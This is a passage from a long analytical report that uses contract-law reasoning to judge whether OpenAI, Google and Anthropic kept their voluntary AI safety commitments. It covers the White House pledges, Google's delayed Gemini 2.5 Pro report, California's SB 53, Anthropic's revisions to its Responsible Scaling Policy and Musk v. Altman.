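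Whether monitoring overhead counts toward the pledge depends on what the monitoring is for. The 2023 plan included automated searches for problematic behaviour, and OpenAI expected some teams to put new methods into use. Monitoring that grew out of such research could reasonably count if it covers systems approaching the abilities OpenAI had in mind. Ordinary security for current models does not, because OpenAI had excluded the safety of current models from the pledge. The company would have to show how much of the overhead belongs to each kind of work.

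The pause and the monitoring are good evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up time and compute for safety in 2026, but they cannot explain why managers refused the Superalignment team's requests in 2023 and 2024, when the company had the promised chips and the team could have used them.

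## The 2023 White House commitments: safety research and safety reports with no due date

OpenAI's compute pledge gave a percentage and an end date. Sixteen days later, OpenAI and six other companies made broader promises at the White House that included neither. They promised to advance AI safety research, in terms so general that almost any research would satisfy them. They also promised to publish a report on each important new model, which is clear enough to judge, but they never wrote down when a report is due.

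### What the companies signed

The first signatories, on 21 July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack new models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming;
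2. share information about dangers with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
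7. prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of these commitments has a due date, although the document says the companies are making them "immediately". In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the document also has no enforcement terms, though the firm thought a federal regulator might treat a broken commitment as deceptive.

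Commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document's examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of the time. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every leading model since. If it means the day each new model comes out, a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to produce a report. The examples favour the 2023 reading. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own best.

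### How long the commitments last

The companies wrote that they "intend" to keep the commitments until there are regulations "covering substantially the same issues". In *Haines*, the judges had to infer how long a sewage agreement should last from its purpose. The White House text states its own end point, which does not include a change of president.

"Intend" is weaker than "promise", however. Wildeford observes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they want, with few immediate consequences. But a company that still says it keeps its commitments has no reason to object when others hold it to the wording.

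### A research promise with almost no limits

Under the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to "advancing AI safety research", as well as to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing the risks of AI. The research promise does badly on the *Jet2* test because it has no clear object. A study of how chatbots affect teenagers, a better filter for insults and a mathematical paper about systems nobody has built yet are all AI safety research. A company could move its entire research staff from one of these subjects to another and still be advancing AI safety research.

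The text also doesn't specify how much research a company must do. The word "generally" makes the commitment even less specific, because it suggests that the signatories did not mean to promise any particular project. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024, the closure raised real doubts about the company's compute pledge. But it did not come close to breaking the White House commitment, because OpenAI still had other people working on safety.

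The companies make a narrower promise about research in the red-teaming commitment, where they commit to "advancing ongoing research in AI safety", including on interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its decisions) and on making models harder to misuse. A critic can at least check whether a company does any work on those two subjects. But a company could answer that "including" only introduces examples, and "ongoing" suggests that it may continue what it was already doing.

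### What would still break the research promise

A company that stopped all its safety research would break the promise on any reading. So would a signatory that never started, because more than three years have passed, which is longer than any reasonable time for beginning. These failures resemble the "substantial discontinuance" in the *Bloor* contract. The courts did not find substantial discontinuance there, even after beer sales had fallen by 63%. A company that cut its safety research by 60% could probably argue, with some justification, that it was still advancing the subject.

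A company would also fail to perform the commitment if it did the research in name only, for example if everything it called safety research turned out to be customer surveys and product testing. Johnson & Johnson did something similar when it counted legal fees as spending on Auris.

Critics have a better argument from the seventh commitment's heading, because it uses the word "prioritize", which implies a comparison with other work. A company has not prioritised research on societal risks if it halves that research in a year when it doubles the rest, even if the half that remains is respectable. This is hard to prove because companies seldom publish their research budgets by subject, so an outsider would usually have to rely on departures, closed teams and what former employees say. The wording also weakens the argument, since the heading applies "prioritize" to research on societal risks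 such as bias and privacy, while the sentence about AI safety research commits companies only to advancing it.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check of all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

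The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The 22.9% given for this commitment in the paper's results section cannot be right, because eleven companies scored nothing and the other five earned at most two of the three available points each, so the average could not exceed about 21%.

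The 53% figure reflects the public evidence the researchers found, so it does not show that the companies did about half of what they promised. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons for silence. For example, publishing details of how it guards its model weights would help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments do not require a company to publish anything about how it carries them out.

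A point can also mislead, because companies often needed only one documented step to earn it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks on watermarking. OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research in the same year that it closed its Superalignment team. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves, so reports that the team had been short of computing power could not affect the score.

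A court judging effort would want to know what the company could have done and why it didn't. It would also place the burden of proof differently from the scoring method. Falstaff had to justify itself only after the seller had shown Falstaff's indifference, but a company being scored has to prove its case from the start and loses the point if it stays silent. That is a reasonable way to encourage openness, but it does not establish that a silent company did nothing.

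The sixth commitment is the exception because it promises publication. If a company's public documents don't describe a model's limitations, the company has not reported them, even if it knows them privately. Wang and colleagues did not give OpenAI two of the seven reporting points, those for limitations and appropriate uses. People can disagree about how much detail is enough, but a zero on a reporting point is close to a finding of nonperformance.

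The researchers had particular trouble with the seventh commitment, calling its indicators "exceptionally broad and difficult to judge" and doubting whether such general promises mean anything. They also recommended a reporting requirement that would address the missing dates. Companies that make commitments like these could have to report, perhaps six months later, on what they had done about each one.

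### Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The reporting commitment is much more definite than the research commitment. Companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A company may leave out results about dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose.

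On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a report. In the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), wrote that an "experimental version" had gone straight to first place "by a significant margin" on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. That result makes it hard to argue that the model fell outside the commitments, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in the Fortune article *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, considered it almost certainly in scope.

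The report came in instalments. The first was a model card, a document that summarises how a company built and tested a model.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Released the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
| 2 April | 8 | Told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Explained that it had published no report because the release was experimental |
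| 16 April | 22 | Published a short model card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | 34 | Added a 17-page document with the results of specific safety tests |
| Late June | About 90 | Published a longer technical report |

The card of 16 April was six pages long according to Fortune and eight according to TIME. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as whether testers could trick the model into helping with bioweapons. UNIDROIT's definition of nonperformance includes defective performance, so a card without the promised test results did not end the delay. The better end date is 28 April, when Google supplied details of specific evaluations.

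The June report, by the Gemini Team (2025), also titled *Gemini 2.5*, shows why the timing mattered, because it contained a warning that became less useful the longer publication was delayed. Google sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of them, but it had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks and had solved 6 of 12 hacking challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level "in the next few months", and had sped up its precautions.

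### The lawmakers' complaint and Google's reply

Google rejected the criticism from the beginning. A spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google also said it would publish a fuller report when it made the final version of the model family available to everyone.

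On 29 August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of a "failure to honour" its word and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The letter relied on a later set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the governments and outside testers involved in each release.

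Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But the letter was mostly about when and how fully Google had disclosed its testing, rather than whether it had tested the model. Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

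PauseAI's own background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is more careful than the letter. It describes the late report as violating only "the spirit" of a promise to assess risks before deployment. The group finds an explicit violation in Google's failure to explain whether governments had taken part in the testing, even after reporters asked. That complaint does not depend on what counts as a reasonable time. But the White House commitments do not require a company to name its testers, so Google's problem under them was the delay.

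### Whether 34 days was a reasonable time

Three or five weeks would be quick in most contract cases. The judge in *Patel* allowed 60 days for the sale of a flat, and Astea's software was not overdue after six months. But what counts as reasonable depends heavily on the purpose of the performance, and the White House text calls for reports because users "should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the AI systems they use". Users needed that information from the first day. The document's introduction also describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and lists publishing the test results as part of that duty. The commitment does not include the word "before", so a report published a few days after release would probably have been acceptable.

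The judge in *Astea* also asked what had caused the delay. Google told Fortune it had tested the model before releasing it. If so, it only had to write up the results, and no outside event prevented that. Bankston suggested instead that Google had not finished testing. That would explain the delay, but it would be worse for Google, because it would have released the model before knowing the results. Either way, Google controlled the timing, since it could have held the model back until the card was ready, and under *Hick* a party gets no extra time for delay it caused itself.

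What rivals were doing in 2025 gives Google some help:

- OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later, exactly as long as Google took to publish its first card.
- OpenAI had published a report on its o3 and o4-mini models by the day after their release in April.
- OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests.
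- Meta published a card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's.
- xAI, which never signed the White House commitments, released Grok 4 in July and had published no report by the end of August.

Wildeford notes that courts deciding whether a company was careless often look at what similar companies do. Google was slow, but so were many similar companies. The o3 report matters more than the others because it shows that a competitor under the same commercial pressure could publish almost at once. UNIDROIT's restaurant example also applies here, since it shows that poor performance is not reasonable just because the average is poor.

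Google's later practice is harder for it to explain away. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the release of Gemini 3 Pro, also a preview, to 18 November 2025. The index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the last update to that model's card, so the card was public by the day of release. This shows that Google could have a card ready on time for an unfinished version of a major model, though it does not prove what Google meant in 2023. Nothing suggests that having a card ready on time had been impossible eight months earlier.

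Together, the factors suggest that Google exceeded a reasonable time for Gemini 2.5 Pro by weeks rather than months. The longer wait until June matters less because the April update had already supplied the main thing missing. A defender of Google could fairly call this late performance rather than refusal, since the company said on 2 April that a report was coming and then published it.

### The "experimental" label

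Google's main defence was that the time for publishing the model card had not started to run. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and that Google makes such releases in a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model. Doshi said Google would publish the card when the model went into production.

The argument would work if Google had lent the model to a few hundred testers, because that could not sensibly be called a "public release", the event the commitment names. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to paying subscribers on the first day, and within days Google had extended it to its hundreds of millions of free users, so the "experimental" label did not make the release a limited test. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", and its monthly roundup, *The latest AI news we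 announced in March*, describes the experimental model as available to "all Gemini users".

In Google's favour, it did not invent the distinction to excuse this delay. Its index of model cards has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a note explains that Google released the model only as experimental. But a company's private practice does not change what it promised the public, just as the sellers' unspoken tax plans did not change the contract in *Patel*. The exception would also let a company skip the report entirely by never declaring a model finished, as the Gemini 2.0 Pro example shows. On Cardozo's approach in *Wood*, that is a good reason to reject the exception.

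### Where California law now sets the date

A month after the lawmakers' letter, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report. A large developer that fails to publish faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

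The statute sets a fixed date for the models it covers, which replaces the argument about reasonable time. A delay of 22 or 34 days would clearly violate it. Google's plan to publish a full report "once per model family" would also violate it if a later model in the family were a substantially modified version.

A developer might again call a release experimental, this time to argue that it did not "deploy" the model under SB 53. The law's definition excludes giving a model to others "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. But a company that gives a model to everyone who uses its app, and boasts of doing so, will have trouble showing that evaluation was the primary purpose.

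The law leaves large gaps. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later training. SB 53 therefore sets no date for reports on those models. The summaries it requires are about catastrophes, meaning events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the White House reports must also cover bias, fairness and ordinary limitations.

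These gaps affect whether the 2023 commitments are still in force, since the companies meant them to last only until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". New York City could not use a later sewage law to escape its promise in *Haines*, but the city's agreement had no such limit. A signatory could reasonably claim that SB 53 has replaced its promise to report catastrophic risks from the largest models, though it would gain little because the law is stricter about timing. It could not make that claim about reports on bias or on models below the threshold, which are still due within a reasonable time of release.

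## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a pledge its author may rewrite

The companies that signed the White House commitments specified when their promises would end, but not how they might change them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of pledges about when the company will hold back its own models, has always included a procedure for amending it. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. In February 2026 it removed the best-known pledge, a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Whether Anthropic broke that promise or used a power it had always had depends on how a right to amend affects a promise.

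### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Each level required its own measures against theft and misuse.

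Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It would test for dangerous abilities during training and at least every three months. If a test showed warning signs and the next level's security measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the risk. If it found that the model was close to the next level, it would not resume training until it had defined that level and put those measures in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

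Nobody could yet specify the safeguards for much more capable models, so Anthropic promised to define them as it went along. It would write its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and its tests for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model. These promises had no calendar dates, but each had an event as its deadline.

Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic also had to record each change in the policy before the change took effect. The company expected most changes to be small. The only substantial loosening it described was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

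### What replaced those promises

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. The company promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The pause promise lasted longer. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 replaced that commitment with a mix of duties, goals and recommendations. The table shows how Anthropic labels them in the July 2026 version, which it still listed as current on 2 December.

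| What Anthropic wrote | Its label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report on its models | Commitment | Every three to six months |
| Have an outside expert review the Risk Report | Commitment | When the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information |
| Delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Commitment | When it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will |
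| Match its competitors' safety, delaying if necessary | Commitment | When it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument |
| Meet the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development | "Public goals", not "hard commitments" | By the target date, where there is one |
| Meet the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry | Recommendation | No unilateral commitment |

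A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. That happens if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

The promise to delay therefore applies only where Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors. A competitor that discloses little can prevent either condition from being met. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the choice to the company.

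### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

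Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it wrote that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build much better defences against misuse. But he thought preparing for ASL-4 would have forced the company either to pause, potentially for years, or to waste effort on long shots. He considers rigid promises risky because a company that predicts the future badly can end up bound to do things that don't improve safety.

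Karnofsky also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 emergency clause was much narrower than this warning, though later versions had a broader exception. He concedes that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

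### The critics' case

Critics answer that the pause was the main point of the policy, and that Anthropic presented it that way. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government in 2023, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Outsiders understood it similarly. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised the pledge in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*: if Anthropic believed AI's capabilities had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them."

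The competitive argument also conflicts with the original text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive added that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic had already rejected this argument in 2023, when it wrote that if other companies' language models pose a danger, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

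The company also decides when to change the policy, and it earns money from the models the policy restricts. A commenter on an earlier revision, in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, called such an ambiguous policy, with such serious conflicts of interest, a "radically insufficient" way to manage the risk. The timing of the rewrite supports this complaint, because Anthropic removed the promise as it was becoming likely to matter. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years.

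Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down. The delay shows that Anthropic can wait for weeks without its competitors' agreement, but it does not resolve Karnofsky's concern about a pause lasting years.

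### When a right to amend empties a promise

Lawyers call a promise illusory if it leaves performance wholly optional, as in "We will pause training if we feel like it." Such a promise binds nobody, because the speaker has given up no freedom and the other side has received nothing in return for its own promise. An unlimited right to rewrite a promise can have the same effect, since a company could delete the promise on the day it fell due.

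A federal appeals court applied this rule in *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012). A gym chain's employee handbook required both sides to take disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court, but the company could revise the handbook. When John Carey, a former employee, sued over unpaid overtime, the company tried to send the case to arbitration. The court, applying Texas law, refused. Because the company could change the arbitration terms after a dispute arose and apply the change to that dispute, its own promise to arbitrate was illusory, and it could not hold Carey to his. The handbook provided for written notice of changes, but notice alone did not make the company's promise binding.

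The Supreme Court of California took a more generous view of a different kind of promise in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 the telephone company told its managers that it would find them other jobs if it eliminated theirs. It said it would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April, although no such change had occurred. Managers who lost their jobs sued.

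A divided court sided with the company, holding that an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. The managers objected that this made the promise illusory. The court answered that Pacific Bell had been bound to follow the policy while it remained in force.

These decisions fit Anthropic's policy because an employer writes its handbook alone, just as an AI developer writes its own safety policy. They do not settle whether anyone could enforce the policy, a question *Musk v. Altman* helps to answer. The 2023 policy had a public procedure for changes but no general rule protecting promises that had already fallen due. A court that followed *Carey* might call the policy illusory because it lacked such a rule. A court that followed *Asmus* would more likely treat the promises as real while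 they lasted and limit how Anthropic could withdraw them.

### Changing the pledge before its condition is met

Under the standard in *Asmus*, Anthropic was probably allowed to withdraw the pause promise. The promise had been in force for 29 months, and Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It had already activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. If its safeguards still matched its models, nothing yet required it to pause.

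Anthropic's position is weakest on how little notice it gave. Pacific Bell's managers had at least five months' warning, whereas Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day it was announced. Some people may have relied on the old policy. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, though he does not say how many were thinking of the pause promise. The natural remedy for short notice would be to keep the old promise in force for a few more months, not to make it permanent.

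A critic could also argue that Anthropic had already reached one of the thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's lower threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, which weakens the argument for nonperformance.

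The promise to define ASL-4 tests is a closer case. Anthropic had to keep it before continuing to train any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. The company withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025 and activated ASL-3 safeguards less than two months later. Training a large model can take months, so a model may have triggered the ASL-3 tests before the withdrawal. If one did, Anthropic withdrew the promise too late.

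Anthropic can point out that the March update did part of the promised work by adding capability thresholds beyond ASL-3. It can also point out that it activated the safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that a model had definitely crossed the threshold. The second answer is weaker because Anthropic designed the 2023 tests to give early warning. Whether this was nonperformance depends mainly on when the warning came, and Anthropic is best placed to supply that date.

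### Changing it afterwards

A developer that deletes a pledge after its condition is met, and then does not carry it out, has failed to perform. Pacific Bell could end its policy for the future but could not take back what its managers had already earned. The promise in *Carey* was illusory because the party that made it could rewrite the terms of an existing dispute.

Anthropic has followed this principle in a minor case. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its tests from three months to six. In the same update it acknowledged that it had finished its latest tests three days late under the old rule, and it did not use the new interval to excuse the delay.

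Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 is harder to judge. On 14 May, it removed the requirement to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not warrant that protection, which may be true. But if it already knew on 14 May that a model needed ASL-3 security, it was obliged to apply the stricter standard to that model.

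The present policy may soon provide another test. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. The duty to obtain an outside review depends on a particular model being highly capable, so it may not have begun. If Anthropic released such a model and then deleted the review requirement before publishing a heavily redacted report on the model, it would still owe a review of that report. But with reasonable notice, it could drop the requirement for later models.

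A company can also avoid a promise by redefining its condition. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic specified that the research threshold would not be met if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Zinner reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved leaned the other way. A court would ask whether the company made the change honestly or to escape a duty. Anthropic published its reasons and declared the threshold met four months later, which suggests that it was not trying to escape one.

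### Missing a target that the company called an aim

If Anthropic misses a target it labelled as an aim, that is neither nonperformance nor withdrawal, because it never promised to reach the target. For example, Anthropic aimed to build a system by 1 January 2027 that would find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had "moderate confidence" of success and called the task a research problem. It finished on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, but it would not have broken a promise if it had tried and failed.

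The label does not cover the duties around the target. Anthropic promised to report whether it meets its goals and to disclose failures in its Risk Reports, so hiding a missed target would break that promise. It also promised to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it could not achieve it. Anthropic would break this efforts clause if it quietly lowered every difficult target.

Anthropic does not always keep its commitments separate from its goals. The policy lists the central logs among the company's plans for automated AI research and introduces them with the words "We will". A footnote describes the list as a summary of "commitments" made elsewhere, but the logs come from the Roadmap, whose targets Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Courts often read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would favour treating the logs as promised. But the express statement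 about the Roadmap is more specific and probably prevails. Anthropic could remove the doubt by marking each item on the list as a commitment or a goal.

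## Musk v. Altman: whether anyone could sue over a pledge

A court could rule on Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise only if someone with a legal right to sue brought a case. Elon Musk tried to establish such a right against OpenAI, which he had co-founded and given about $38 million. He accused its leaders of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had made a binding promise or broken one.

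### The founding promises

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. Its founding papers described a charity, "not organized for the private gain of any person", which would share its technology openly "when applicable". No document set out the terms of Musk's gifts. His case relied largely on emails, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes. In one June 2015 exchange, Altman described plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

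By September 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit arm. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk had in effect demanded an assurance, but Altman expressed only enthusiasm and promised nothing about the future.

Brockman's later assurance was closer to an efforts clause. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). That promise has a clear aim but no end date. Brockman's private notes from November 2017 suggest that he already doubted it. He wrote that he could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing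 b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was struck by how little Musk had put in writing. At a hearing in February 2025, she said it was "just a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). A month later, she called his chances of winning "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial.

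### Why no contract claim reached the jury

Musk first argued that the emails formed an express contract, meaning one stated in words. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She allowed a second claim to continue, based on an implied-in-fact contract, which a court infers from what the parties did. At that stage she had to decide only whether Musk had adequately described such a contract, not whether one existed.

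The judge later made Musk choose between overlapping claims. In October 2025 he dropped his implied-contract claim and kept one for unjust enrichment, which alleges that the defendant is unfairly keeping a benefit it received at the claimant's expense. The case therefore cannot settle whether friendly emails and repeated payments can turn a founding ideal into a contract.

Musk's other main claim was for breach of a charitable trust. A donor can create such a trust by giving money for a specific charitable purpose, rather than for a charity's general purposes, and the recipient must then use the money for that purpose. OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no trust for Musk to enforce. Musk replied that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open. Gonzalez Rogers left that dispute for trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make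 Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), the defence told jurors that nobody had shown any restrictions on Musk's donations.

### A verdict about the calendar

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that both claims had been filed too late. Their role was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers was free to disagree, but she accepted the finding as the court's own and dismissed the case (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). A related claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust failed for the same reason.

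The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, as saying the jury had found that Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts". Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. The verdict supports neither statement, because a claim brought too late can be true or false.

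Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026)). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one (Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Even a successful appeal would probably concern only the timing of the suit, so it would reopen the question of OpenAI's promises without answering it.

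### When OpenAI would have broken its promise

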